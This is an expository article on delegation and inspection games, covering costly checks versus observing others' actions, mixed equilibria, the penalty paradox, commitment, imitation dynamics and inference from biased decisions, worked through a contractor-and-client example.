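# Following observed actions instead of paying to verify in delegation and inspection games

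## What is a delegation game, and what does it mean to follow an observed action?

A delegation game models what happens when one party hands a task to another and can find out how it was done only by paying to check. For example, a client hires a contractor to rewire her house. He can use the grade of cable specified in the contract, or use cheaper cable and keep the difference. Once the walls are plastered, the two jobs look the same. The client can pay an electrician to open a wall and test the circuit to find out which cable he used. Or she can save the fee and rely on the decisions he makes on the job, how he behaved on earlier jobs, and whether neighbours who hired him hired him again, all of which she can observe for free.

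Researchers have mostly studied her two options, checking and watching, separately. Checking is studied in work on inspection games, which Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, trace to the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor the arms control treaties they had signed. They list later uses in tax inspection, auditing, environmental protection and quality control in supply chains. The work on watching comes from the theory of repeated games and from research on observational learning, which is how people learn by seeing what others do.

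The *overseer* entrusts a task to the *agent*. The agent *complies* if he does the job as agreed, and commits a *violation* if he does not.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses "delegation game" in a different sense, for games in which several principals (the people who delegate) each send an agent to play on their behalf, as when two self-driving cars choose routes for their passengers and end up in the same traffic. The passengers in that model make no moves. Their concerns are whether each car's goals match its passenger's and whether the cars can keep out of each other's way. Here, a delegation game is played between an overseer and the agent she hired, and the overseer chooses whether to check the agent. Other overseers matter only because she can watch them.

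### A running example

Suppose, for illustration, that a check costs the client c = 1. If it uncovers bad cable, she gains b = 4 because the contractor has to fix the work. The contractor gains g = 2 by using the bad cable and loses f = 8 if she catches him. A *payoff* is what a player ends up with for a given pair of choices. Each player chooses without seeing the other's choice.

| | Overseer checks | Overseer does not check |
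|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | agent −6, overseer 3 | agent 2, overseer 0 |
| Agent complies | agent 0, overseer −1 | agent 0, overseer 0 |

The game has the same layout as the inspection game in Rauhut and Junker (2009), *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. A contractor who is caught keeps the 2 he saved but pays 8, so he ends at −6. The client who catches him collects 4 and pays 1 for the check.

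The client's payoff in the top right cell is zero, even though she has bad cable in her walls, because in this form of the game b measures only the difference a check makes when there is something to find. Subtracting a fixed loss from her payoff in both cells where the contractor violates would not change her incentive to check, but it would make her care more about whether he is honest. Kolokoltsov and colleagues include such a loss in their version, and they also allow an inspection to miss a violation sometimes. In the running example, a check never misses one.

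A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own choice. None of the four cells is one. If the client does not check, the contractor does better to violate (2 against 0). If he violates, she does better to check (3 against 0). If she checks, he does better to comply (0 against −6). If he complies, she does better to skip the check and save the fee (0 against −1).

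A *mixed equilibrium*, in which the players randomise, can be stable. The client checks only some jobs, and the contractor cheats on only some. Each player's odds have to leave the other indifferent between the two options, because a player who strictly preferred one would always take it and the circle would start again. Rauhut and Junker compare this to a penalty kick, where a goalkeeper who always dived left would soon meet strikers who always shot right. The *checking rate*, m, is the probability that the overseer checks in a given round, and the four numbers above determine it.

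The game changes if the client can make a *commitment*, which means fixing a checking policy in advance and keeping to it even when she would gain by not checking. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership, where the inspector announces a strategy and commits himself to it. In von Stengel (2014), *Recursive Inspection Games*, a roulette wheel or another device with odds anyone can verify determines in each period whether the inspector goes out. The bottom row of the table shows why such a device is needed. If the announcement works and the contractor complies, every check costs the client 1 and finds nothing, so she would like to stop. A contractor who expects her to stop will go back to the cheap cable, so the announcement works only if she cannot quietly drop it.

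### Seeing and checking

*Observation* means seeing what someone did without learning whether it was the right or honest thing to do. *Verification*, or a check, means paying to learn whether the agent complied or what the true state of affairs is.

Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) use online shopping to motivate their model in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*. A buyer can see that a parcel has arrived, but checking whether the goods inside are genuine takes time she could have spent on something else. Most models of repeated play leave out this step, as they point out. In those models, a player who sees a partner's move knows immediately and without effort whether it was cooperative. That simplification is reasonable when cooperation is easy to see, but not when it has to be checked, as with the parcel.

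Terms vary between literatures, which can mislead. *Auditing, Disclosure, and Verification in Decentralized Decision Problems* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2016) studies a decision-maker who takes over from another, such as a new manager or a party that has just won office. Her predecessor knew something about the state of the world that she does not. She can rely on the message he left, look at the policy he chose, or investigate the state directly. The paper calls looking at the policy an audit, but in the terms used here it is an observation. In the model, this audit is free, while direct investigation has a vanishingly small cost. Conversely, in some repeated games a player pays to see the partner's move, which comes already labelled as cooperation or defection. Paying to see it counts as a check here, even if the model uses another name.

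An overseer who does not check may never learn what happened. In von Stengel's model, the inspector learns of a violation only if he inspects during the period when it happens. The inspectee knows more, because he can count the inspector's visits. Earlier models often assumed that the inspector somehow learned afterwards what he had missed, which von Stengel thinks is questionable in practice. He instead finds payoffs under which the inspector's best plan does not depend on the missing facts. In most delegation problems the overseer's best plan does depend on them, so anything she could infer about the uninspected periods would be useful.

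### What an overseer can follow

The easiest evidence for the client to get is the contractor's present choice. Suppose he inspects an old fuse box and decides whether to replace it. The client cannot judge a fuse box, but she can see what he decided. If he replaces only dangerous ones, she can learn from his decision what an electrician's report would have told her, and plan the rest of the work around it. But if he makes his money on replacements and would fit a new box in any house, she learns nothing about the state of this one. So the value of observing an agent's present choice depends on whether he would have chosen differently had the facts been different, and on whether he knows that someone is watching. In the model of Anderlini and colleagues, the first decision-maker changes his policy when he expects his successor to draw conclusions from it.

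The agent's past moves are evidence of what he tends to do. The best-known rule for acting on them is *tit-for-tat*, in which a player cooperates first and then does whatever the partner did in the previous round. ("Partner" is the usual word when the two sides play as equals and either can let the other down.) Relying on a record instead of a check has two weaknesses. First, a record does not show what the agent did today, and some agents behave well only until the overseer relaxes. Perret and colleagues include such a strategy in their simulations, alongside *trust-based cooperation*, in which a player checks only occasionally once the partner has a good enough record. Second, a record is only as good as the checks that went into it. If an agent has rewired five houses and nobody opened a wall to inspect the work, his record shows only that the lights came on.

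The client can also follow other overseers. If a neighbour paid for an inspection and then rehired the same contractor, her choice reflects the result of that inspection, and the client can use it without paying. But perhaps she rehired him only because someone across the street had done so. An *information cascade* is a run of decisions in which each person copies earlier ones and adds no information of their own. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) defines a person as being in a cascade when her best action is the same whatever her private information is. Someone watching her then learns nothing about what she knew. The client may therefore be unable to tell a neighbour who inspected from one who copied, since both may hire the contractor. Written reviews do not remove the problem because, as Perret and colleagues note, telling real reviews from fake ones is itself slow and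 difficult.

### Copying and inferring

Following an observed action can mean copying it, or it can mean inferring what the other person must have known to act that way and then choosing for oneself. When both people want the same thing and face the same options, the two approaches often lead to the same action.

Copying an observed action and inferring information from it lead to different decisions when the two people want different things. Suppose a departing manager likes bigger budgets than his successor does, and always sets the figure 2 above what she would think right if she knew the market as he does. If she sees a budget of 12, she could copy it, or she could correct for his taste for spending and set 10, which is what she would have chosen with full information. In equilibrium, the second decision-maker in Anderlini and colleagues' model makes this kind of correction whenever she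 observes her predecessor's action. To do so, she has to know how far his preferences lie from hers. If he had no taste for big budgets after all, 12 was the right figure and she would have done better to copy it.

Copying can also be useful when other people's actions reveal no new facts about the problem. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) reports an experiment in which all the relevant data were public, yet participants did better when they could see each other's actions. Perhaps some of them made better use of the data, and the rest gained by copying them. In a companion experiment, each participant's data were private. Comparing participants who saw their peers' past actions with those who did not measures how much hidden information the first group extracted from those actions.

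An overseer often cannot literally copy an agent. The client can hire the contractor because her neighbour did, but she cannot copy the contractor's choice of cable, because choosing cable is not among her options. She needs a rule that turns his action into one of hers, such as "if he replaced the fuse box, budget for new circuits as well". The term *copying overseer* therefore means any overseer who does not verify and whose decision depends only on the observed actions of others, whether she imitates them or reasons carefully about them. She never pays c, and her checking rate is m = 0.

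Tit-for-tat is hard to classify because its rule is to copy the partner's last move, but a player must know whether that move was cooperative to follow it. If finding out costs money, a tit-for-tat player pays every round, and in the model of Perret and colleagues such a player therefore checks more than one who uses trust-based cooperation. Tit-for-tat describes a copying overseer only if the overseer can plainly see both the partner's move and whether it was honest.

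In the running example, the copying overseer saves 1 every time she would otherwise have checked, but she gives up two benefits of checking. A check catches violations that have happened, which is worth 4 to her when there is one to catch. The prospect of a check also discourages violations, because the contractor stands to lose 8. If she has nothing informative to follow, he can take his 2 on every job at no risk. A neighbour's bad experience may keep her from hiring him at all, which partly substitutes for catching him. It substitutes for the deterrent only if losing her custom hurts him about as much as the penalty would have and he expects the news to reach her.

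## How much checking happens when there is nothing to follow?

Suppose the client sees none of the contractor's decisions, knows nothing about his earlier jobs and has no neighbours to ask. How often she checks then depends on the four quantities in the running example: the cost of a check (c), her benefit from catching a violation (b), his gain from violating (g) and his loss if she catches him (f). With these symbols in place of the numbers, the game looks like this.

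| | Overseer checks | Overseer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | agent g − f, overseer b − c | agent g, overseer 0 |
| Agent complies | agent 0, overseer −c | agent 0, overseer 0 |

This analysis applies when b is larger than c and f is larger than g. If a check cost more than it could recover, she would never check. If the fine were smaller than the gain, he would cheat even if he knew she would check. When both conditions hold, no pair of fixed choices is stable, because in every cell one player would gain by switching, just as in the table with numbers.

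If an agent is certain to comply, the overseer has no reason to check, and without checks the agent has no reason to comply. The same problem arises when the overseer decides how much to spend on inspection rather than whether to inspect. Kolokoltsov and Yang (2015), in *Inspection games in a mean field setting*, model one inspector and a large population whose members choose how serious an offence to commit. The inspector sees the overall level of crime and sets her budget in response, and her best budget falls as the population becomes more honest.

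### The mixed equilibrium

Let q be the probability that the contractor violates. If the client checks, she gets b − c with probability q and −c otherwise, which comes to qb − c on average. If she does not check, she gets 0. She is indifferent when the two are equal:

q = c/b

The contractor's calculation works the same way. If he violates, he gets g − f with probability m, the checking rate, and g otherwise, which comes to g − mf. If he complies, he gets 0. He is indifferent when

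m = g/f

With c = 1, b = 4, g = 2 and f = 8, he cheats with probability 25%, and she checks with probability 25%. Neither sees the other's choice in advance, so over 100 jobs she catches him on only about 6 of the 25 or so where he cheats. She finds good cable in three-quarters of her checks, and three-quarters of the bad cable stays in the wall because she never checks it.

The inspector has to check at a rate that leaves the inspectee indifferent between violating and complying, so her checking rate depends only on his payoffs. His violation rate likewise depends only on her payoffs, because it has to leave her indifferent between checking and not checking.

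Halving the cost of a check to c = 0.5 cuts the worker's violations from 25% to 12.5% of jobs, while the inspector still checks 25%. If he kept cheating on a quarter of jobs, she would gain by checking every job at the lower cost, and he would have to stop.

In equilibrium, the client earns no more by checking than by not checking. Over 100 jobs, she pays an average of 25 for checks and recovers 25 from the 6.25 violations they catch. She could skip the check on any single job and be no worse off, but if she always skipped, a contractor who learned this would cheat on every job.

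Because a check earns her nothing on average, even a weak clue is valuable if it costs nothing. Suppose she can sort the jobs into two equal groups, and the contractor has cheated on 40% of the jobs in one group and 10% in the other. A check in the first group earns her 0.4 × 4 − 1 = 0.6 on average, while a check in the second loses her 0.6. If she checks only the first group, her checks make a profit instead of breaking even. The profit lasts only until he works out which jobs look suspicious to her and changes where he cheats. She could also ask him which jobs need a check, though he may prefer not to say.

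### The penalty paradox

If the fine doubles to f = 16, the checking rate falls to 2/16, or 12.5%. The violation rate stays at 25% because that rate is c/b, which does not depend on f. Over 100 jobs, the client catches about 3 violations instead of 6, and about 22 go undetected instead of 19. The penalty paradox is this result, in which a heavier fine reduces checking but does not change the violation rate.

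Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, derived the result for drivers who may speed and police who may patrol. He contrasts the driver with someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella. That person can reasonably treat the chance of rain as fixed, because it doesn't depend on anyone's decisions. But drivers' decisions affect the chance of meeting a patrol, since police who find no speeding would rather save the cost of patrolling. Tsebelis calls treating a rational opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who wrongly believed he was alone. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, draw a similar line between inspection games and quality control, where faults occur by accident and nobody is trying to hide them.

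Doubling the fine would deter cheating at first, as in the familiar argument for heavy fines. If the client still checked 25% of jobs, cheating would earn the contractor 2 − 0.25 × 16 = −2 on average, so he would stop. Her checks would then find nothing, and she would cut them. Once she checked fewer than 12.5% of jobs, cheating would be profitable again. Tsebelis accepts that a higher penalty may well reduce violations in the short run, but his claim is about where the two sides settle after each has adjusted to the other.

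Rewarding good behaviour does not reduce cheating either. Suppose the client pays the contractor a bonus of 1 whenever he complies, whether or not she checks. (This is an idealisation, since without checking she would not know whether he had complied.) He is then indifferent between cheating and complying when 2 − 8m = 1, so the checking rate m falls to 12.5% and he still cheats on a quarter of the jobs. Tsebelis proves that, in his model, welfare policies that make an honest life more attractive likewise reduce policing and leave crime unchanged.

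The paradox depends on b staying the same when f rises. That is reasonable for a police officer who gets the same credit for an arrest whatever the court decides, but not for a client who receives the fine as compensation. In the game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues analyse, the inspector collects the fine, and an undetected violation costs the inspector exactly what it earns the violator. Catching a violation is therefore worth as much to the inspector as it costs the agent, so b equals f, and a higher fine lowers both the violation rate and the checking rate. In the running example, suppose the contractor's fine of 8 goes to the client on top of the 4 she gains from the repair. Then b = 12, and the violation rate settles at 1/12, or about 8%. If the fine doubles, b becomes 20 and the violation rate falls to 5%.

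Kolokoltsov and colleagues also consider inspections that can miss a violation, which makes both violations and checks more frequent. If the client's electrician finds bad cable only half the time, a check is worth half as much to the client and deters the contractor half as much, so violations and checks both rise from 25% to 50%.

So whether a heavier fine reduces violations depends partly on who receives it. It also depends on whether people adjust to each other as the theory assumes, which laboratory experiments have tested.

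### What commitment changes

In the game so far, the client decides separately for each job whether a check is worth it. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, allowed the inspector to announce the probability of an inspection in advance. The other player cannot make a similar announcement, because he has already promised to do his duty and so cannot openly threaten to break his word.

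To work out what the announcement is worth, we need to include the harm from bad cable in the client's payoffs. Suppose bad cable costs her 4, and the repair she gets when she catches the contractor undoes all of that harm. If she cannot commit, he cheats on a quarter of the jobs and she loses 1 per job on average, however often she checks. If she instead commits to checking slightly more than 25% of jobs, cheating earns him slightly less than complying, so he complies every time. She then has no bad cable and pays only for the checks, about 0.25 per job.

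At a checking rate of exactly 25%, the agent is indifferent between complying and not complying. Maschler assumed that an indifferent agent would choose what suits the inspector. Von Stengel justifies this assumption on the grounds that if the agent did anything else, the inspector could raise the rate by a tiny amount and make him strictly prefer to comply. So the inspector commits to the same checking rate as in the original game. The agent's behaviour changes, but his expected payoff does not, since he was already indifferent.

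| | Checking rate | Violation rate | Client's average payoff per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 25% | 25% | −1 |
| No commitment, fine doubled | 12.5% | 25% | −1 |
| No commitment, cost of a check halved | 25% | 12.5% | −0.5 |
| Commitment | 25% | 0% | −0.25 |
| Commitment, fine doubled | 12.5% | 0% | −0.125 |
| Commitment, cost of a check halved | 25% | 0% | −0.125 |

Commitment removes the paradox. A heavier fine then lets the client deter the contractor with half as many checks, whereas without commitment it does nothing for her. This advantage depends on how much harm a violation does. In this example, if bad cable cost her less than 1 per job, she would do better to tolerate some cheating than to pay for enough checks to prevent it all.

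As before, the difficulty is keeping to the policy when the checks find nothing. The client might want to drop it, and anyone who judged the checks by how many violations they found would want to end them too.

### Spreading a few checks over many jobs

An overseer may have a fixed number of checks instead of paying for each one. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector who can examine only a limited number of items or events. These might be items from an assembly line under a treaty limiting military production, or tremors that could be secret nuclear tests. The inspector has to decide when to use each inspection, and the other side can count how many remain.

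The smallest case has two jobs and one check. The client has already paid for the check, the contractor intends to cheat at most once, and he sees whether she uses the check on the first job. If she saves it, she will certainly use it on the second. She checks the first job with probability p. If he cheats on the first job, he gets −6 with probability p and 2 otherwise, or 2 − 8p on average. If he waits, he can cheat safely on the second job only if she has used up the check, so waiting gives him 2p on average. The two averages are equal when p = 1/5.

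So she checks the first job 20% of the time and saves the check for the second job the other 80%. Checking the first job might catch him cheating, but saving the check keeps him from cheating on the second. If she checked the first job half the time, he would wait, and half the time he could cheat on the second job without risk.

Von Stengel solved the general version of this game. With one check and any number of periods, the inspector checks every period except the last with the same probability, and the last with a higher probability that depends on the size of the penalty compared with the gain from a successful violation. In the running example, the contractor gets −6 if she catches him and 2 if she does not, so the last job is four times as likely to be checked as any other. With three jobs, the probabilities are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. If being caught stops the violation but carries no further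 penalty, every period is equally likely to be checked, and an inspector with two checks for ten periods inspects the first with probability 2/10.

Von Stengel proves that, in games of this kind, the inspector's best schedule is independent of the violations he missed if and only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what that violation would have earned.

Commitment also helps the inspector here. If she announces the schedule and keeps to it, the agent complies for as long as any inspections remain. Because he can count them, he knows when they run out, and he then violates in every remaining period, up to the number of violations he had planned. In the two-job example, he complies on the first job and cheats on the second only if the client has already used her check, which happens one time in five. She never catches him, because she has no check left when he cheats.

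### When players imitate instead of calculating

All these results assume that the players reach the equilibrium. Tsebelis argued that they can do so without being very rational, by simply switching to whatever has been working better. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, examined what happens when a limited number of people learn this way.

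Their model has one population of citizens (agents here) and one of inspectors (overseers here). At each step, the computer randomly picks two pairs, each with one agent and one overseer, to play the game. If the second agent earns more than the first, the first adopts his strategy with a probability equal to the difference in their payoffs divided by Δ, the largest of g, f − g, c and b − c. This choice of Δ keeps every probability at or below 1. The overseers compare payoffs in the same way, using the same Δ.

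In very large populations, chance averages out. If q is now the share of agents who violate, m the share of overseers who check, and α the number of overseers per agent, the shares change according to

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(g − mf)/Δ

dm/dt = m(1 − m)(bq − c)/(αΔ)

The share of agents who violate grows while fewer than g/f of the overseers check, and the share of overseers who check grows while more than c/b of the agents violate. The two shares circle the mixed equilibrium forever, on a loop that depends on where they started.

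The paradox still holds on average, because the average violation rate over one full loop is c/b, whatever the fine. Dividing the second equation by m(1 − m) and averaging over the loop gives zero on the left side, since m ends where it began, so the average of bq − c must also be zero. A heavy fine can make the swings larger. In one of Ishikawa and Fontanari's examples, a very heavy fine drives violations close to 100% at the peak of each cycle.

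In a finite population, chance eventually pushes the system off the loop until only one strategy is left among the agents and one among the overseers. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 agents and 100 overseers, with half the agents violating and half the overseers checking at the start. A check cost 1 and a catch was worth 4, as in the running example. They ran each combination of settings 100,000 times and counted the runs in which violations disappeared for good.

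With the gain held fixed, violations almost always disappeared when the fine was very large. They also disappeared when the fine was only slightly larger than the gain, and were most likely to take over at fines in between. With a very large fine, punished agents switch to compliance almost at once while overseers change slowly, so the last violator disappears before the overseers stop checking. With a small fine, checking tends to rise until every overseer does it. There is then no overseer left who doesn't check for the others to copy, so checking continues and violations slowly die out.

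The size of the fine therefore matters in this model, contrary to the original paradox, but much of the effect comes from two assumptions. One is that players only copy each other. Once the last violator has gone, no agent violates again, even if every overseer has stopped checking and a violator could gain g at no risk. A real contractor could think of violating on his own, and a client who had given up checking could still call an electrician. If players occasionally tried something that nobody around them was doing, no strategy would disappear permanently.

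The other assumption is that the populations share the same Δ. A fine of 200 makes Δ large, which makes overseers slower to copy each other, although they never pay the fine. Ishikawa and Fontanari's explanation of why heavy fines work relies on this slowness. If each population had its own Δ, a heavier fine would not slow the overseers down, and the explanation would fail.

The fine loses its influence again when there are very few overseers for each agent. A small population of overseers changes quickly, so the outcome depends on whether checking is profitable at the start. If more than c/b of the agents violate at first, all the overseers take up checking and violations die out. If fewer do, checking loses money, all the overseers give it up, and eventually every agent violates. With the numbers used here, a population that starts with 10% violators tends to end up with only violators,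 while one that starts with 50% tends to end up with none. Ishikawa and Fontanari caution that this explanation is too simple for their most extreme simulations, which have only two overseers, because chance has too strong an effect.

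## When does a partner's action reveal what a check would have shown?

The client in the inspection game learns nothing about her wiring unless she pays for a check. An overseer is in a better position if she can watch a decision by someone who already knows what a check would find. For example, the departing manager's successor can see the budget he set. Let θ be the budget she would choose if she knew the market as well as he does, and suppose θ is 10. He likes to spend 2 more than that, so he sets 12. She knows his preference, so she subtracts 2 and gets 10 without paying a consultant for a market report.

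He cares only about his own budget, and nothing she concludes from it affects him, so he picks the figure he likes best. That figure is different for each value of θ, so she can work out θ from the budget she sees if she knows how much he likes to overspend.

### When he knows she will read his budget

Now suppose he also wants the budget she sets after he leaves to be 2 above θ. Anderlini and colleagues measure each person's loss as the sum of the squared distances between each budget and the figure that person wants. If he sets 12 and she subtracts 2, he loses nothing on his own budget and 4 on hers, because she spends 10 and he wanted 12. If he sets 13, she spends 11, and he loses only 1 on each budget. So he overspends to make her think the market is better than it is.

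She can anticipate this and subtract 3, but then his best budget is 13.5. If she subtracts 3.5, his best budget is 13.75. The steps keep shrinking, and the process settles where he sets a budget of 14 and she subtracts 4.

At 14 he no longer fools her, since she spends 10 just as before. But he would do worse by going back to 12, because she would still subtract 4, conclude that θ was 8 and spend 8. He would then lose 16, whereas at 14 he loses 4 on each budget, or 8 in total. She is worse off too. She pays no fee for the information, but she wanted his budget to be 10, and his extra spending raises her loss on it from 4 to 16.

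The same result follows for any bias, written here as β. Let α(θ) be the budget he sets when the state is θ, and let A(a) be the budget she sets after seeing him spend a. He chooses a to minimise

(a − θ − β)² + (A(a) − θ − β)²

At the minimum, a small change in a makes no difference to him, so

(a − θ − β) + (A(a) − θ − β)A′(a) = 0

If she reads him correctly, A(a) = θ, and the second bracket is −β. Her rule also has to undo his, so A′(a) = 1/α′(θ). Substituting both gives

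(α(θ) − θ − β)α′(θ) = β

The rule α(θ) = θ + 2β solves this equation and, with β = 2, gives the budget of 14. Infinitely many other rules also solve it, but Anderlini and colleagues prove that both people do worse under all of them, because he distorts his budget even more and she still infers θ correctly. If both give the later budget a weight δ below 1, he adds (1 + δ)β instead of 2β, so with δ = 0.5 he would set 13.

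She can still infer θ from his distorted budget, but she has to know whether he expected her to look. If he thought his budget was private and set 12, and she subtracted 4, she would spend 8 when she should have spent 10. He also needs enough room to distort, which he has in the model because he can choose any number. If head office capped budgets at 14 and he otherwise followed the same rule, he would spend 14 whenever θ was 10 or more, and she could not tell those markets apart by looking. The contractor can only replace the fuse box or leave it alone, so his decision can reveal at most which side of some threshold the box is on.

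### Why nobody pays for the check

Instead of looking at the budget, the successor in the full model can rely on a message from the manager or pay to verify θ. The message costs him nothing to send and may be false. The verification fee is so small that she pays it whenever knowing θ would improve her decision at all. Before he acts, she can also commit to relying on his message alone, and he knows whether she has.

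If she has made no such commitment, she will not rely on his message, because he has a reason to mislead her. If she believed whatever he wrote, he would write 12 when θ was 10. In equilibrium she may be able to narrow down θ from his messages, but she cannot learn its exact value from them. She would rather pay to learn it, because the fee is negligible.

But if he expected her to pay for a check, his budget could not affect her beliefs, so he would set it at 12. She could work out θ from that budget for free, and the check would be a waste of money. So in equilibrium she looks at the budget instead of paying for a check. The budget has to reveal θ exactly, because she would pay for a check if she had any doubt left.

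Nobody pays for a check in this model, but the result depends on a check being possible. Without that option, she might settle for his message, and then his budget would not need to reveal θ.

In *Do Actions Speak Louder than Words?*, an earlier version of the paper, Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff (2014) note that the argument against paying needs only that a check cost more than a look. That is enough for the step where she replaces a check with a free look, but the other steps also need the check to be cheap compared with the value of the information it would add. Suppose his budget told her only that θ was either 9 or 11, with equal probability. She would set 10 and lose 1 either way, so she would pay at most 1 to find out which. If checks are expensive, he can leave her uncertain as long as resolving the uncertainty is worth no more to her than a check costs.

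Sometimes no check is possible. The 2014 version gives the example of insider trading, where US regulators usually cannot find out what a trader knew, so they look for unusual trades before a company's announcement. Like the successor, they infer private knowledge from actions, but they cannot verify it if the actions are ambiguous. The model's guarantee that actions reveal everything does not apply to these regulators.

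### Ideological and agency bias

So far the manager has wanted both budgets to be higher than his successor would like. Anderlini and colleagues call this *ideological bias*, because political parties often disagree in this way. In their example, a Carbon Party holds power first and a Green Party replaces it. Regardless of the climate science, the Carbon Party wants higher emissions than the Green Party does, both while it governs and afterwards. If it expects the Green Party to infer the science from its policy, it has a reason to allow even more emissions than it wants, to make the science look more reassuring.

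Under *agency bias*, each person wants to spend more while in charge and wants the other to spend less. A manager may enjoy the company jet while running the firm, but after he leaves and becomes a shareholder, he would rather his successor flew commercial. In the budget example, each wants to spend 12 when in charge and wants the other to spend 10.

He now has a reason to make the market look worse than it is, which he can do only by cutting his own budget. Suppose she assumes that he spends θ, so she spends 2 more than he did. If he spends 12, she spends 14, which is 4 more than he wants, and he loses 16. If he spends 10, she spends 12, and he loses 4 on each budget, or 8 in total. No other budget gives him a smaller loss, so her assumption is correct. His wish to spend more and his wish to restrain her cancel out, and she gets what she wants in both periods.

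The next table compares the outcomes when θ is 10 and the bias is 2. If she commits not to look, her decision depends on what she already knew about θ. The table assumes that his messages are worthless and that θ has a standard deviation of 3. The losses are averages over the possible values of θ.

| | His budget | Her budget | His loss | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological bias, she looks | 14 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
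| Ideological bias, she commits not to look | 12 | average θ | 13 | 13 |
| Agency bias, she looks | 10 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Agency bias, she commits not to look | 12 | average θ + 2 | 13 | 13 |

Under agency bias, she should look no matter how large the bias is. This assumes that the two of them settle on the equilibrium that is best for her, whichever option she takes.

### Why she may commit not to look

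With ideological bias, the table shows that she does better by giving up free information. If she commits to ignoring his budget, he cannot use it to influence her, so he spends 12 instead of 14 and her loss on his budget falls from 16 to 4. If his messages are worthless, she also has to guess θ, which adds an average loss of 9, the variance of θ. Her total loss is then 13 instead of 16, and any useful information in his messages would lower it further.

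For a general bias β, she loses 4β² if she looks and at most β² plus the variance of θ if she does not. So she is sure to prefer not looking when

β > √(Var(θ)/3)

With a standard deviation of 3, the threshold is about 1.7. If the bias is at or below the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which she looks, but there may be others in which his messages are good enough that she prefers not to look.

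He loses 2β² if she looks, and β² plus the variance if she does not look and his messages are worthless. So with a bias of 2, he would prefer her to look, even though she would rather commit to not looking. Once the bias exceeds 3, both prefer that she commit to not looking.

This commitment is hard for her to keep. After he has spent 12, she could read his budget and set exactly 10. If he expects her to read it, he will spend 14 instead. The client in the inspection game had to keep paying for checks that found nothing, whereas the successor has to leave useful information unread, which may be harder to prove.

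His expectation that she will look hurts her, although the information itself helps her. If she could read a budget he thought was private, he would spend 12, she would spend 10 and her total loss would be only 4. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) make the same point about competing firms in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*. A firm that can see its rival's output may earn less than one that cannot, but only because the rival knows its output is being observed.

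Anderlini and colleagues think their results fit the way companies and governments behave. They expect agency bias in companies, which generally treat audits as good practice. They expect ideological bias in politics, where people often dismiss investigations of a previous government as witch hunts and the parties have few ways to bind themselves not to investigate. National security is an exception, since governments do agree to keep some matters from public audit. These examples illustrate the model but do not test it. For instance, companies also audit to catch fraud, which the model leaves out because the only disagreement in it is about how much to spend.

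### When looking itself costs something

Looking at the manager's budget was free, but Anderlini and colleagues show that their results still hold with a small charge for it, because the manager knows something about the market that his successor does not. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower responds, and the leader often gains by committing to a move that the follower then has to adapt to. *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Vardy, 2004) examines what happens to this advantage when the leader has no private information and the follower must pay to see the move.

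Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer use a game between two firms. The leader chooses a moderate or large output, and the follower chooses a moderate or small one.

| | Follower produces moderate output | Follower produces small output |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces moderate output | leader 6, follower 6 | leader 10, follower 4 |
| Leader produces large output | leader 4, follower 1 | leader 7, follower 2 |

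If the follower sees the leader's output for free, the leader produces the large amount, the follower's best response is to produce little, and the leader earns 7. If the follower cannot see it, the leader does better with moderate output whatever the follower does. The follower knows this, so both choose moderate output and earn 6, which is 1 less than the leader earns when the follower sees its output.

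Now the follower must pay a small fee c to see the leader's output. In a pure equilibrium, where neither firm randomises, the follower correctly predicts that output and so has no reason to pay. But if the follower never looks, the leader cannot gain by committing to a large output. If the follower expected the large output, it would produce little without looking, and the leader would switch to moderate output and earn 10. The only pure equilibrium is therefore the one where both choose moderate output. Vardy proved that the leader has no advantage in any pure equilibrium, however small the fee.

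The leader can regain its advantage if both firms randomise. Suppose the leader produces the large amount with probability 1 − c/2, where c is the fee for looking, so a fee of 0.1 gives 95%. The follower looks three-quarters of the time and gives its best response to what it sees. Otherwise, it assumes the output is large and produces little. The leader earns 7 from a large output, because the follower produces little whether or not it looks. From a moderate output, the leader earns 6 when the follower looks and 10 when it does not, which also averages 7. The leader therefore keeps its whole advantage, provided the fee is below 2/3.

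These probabilities are the same as in the inspection game. The follower needs to know only the leader's output, so paying to see it is a check, and a moderate output is the violation. If the follower doesn't check, the violation earns the leader 10 instead of 7, a gain of g = 3. A check reduces the violating leader's payoff from 10 to 6, a loss of f = 4. Finding the violation raises the follower's payoff from 4 to 6, a benefit of b = 2. The follower therefore checks with probability g/f = 3/4, and the leader violates with probability c/b = c/2, where c is the cost of a check. As in the inspection game, lowering c reduces violations but doesn't change the checking rate.

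Unlike the client, the follower can protect itself without looking, by producing a moderate amount. This allows another mixed equilibrium, in which the leader produces the large amount with probability c, and the follower looks two-thirds of the time and produces the moderate amount otherwise. The leader then earns only 6. So randomising allows the leader to keep its advantage but does not guarantee it.

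In some games the leader cannot randomise in equilibrium. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies contests such as lobbying, where each side can spend any amount to improve its chance of winning. Whatever the leader believes about the follower, it has a single best level of spending. It therefore always chooses that level, and the follower, who can work out what it is, never pays to look. The leader's advantage disappears completely, even if looking costs almost nothing.

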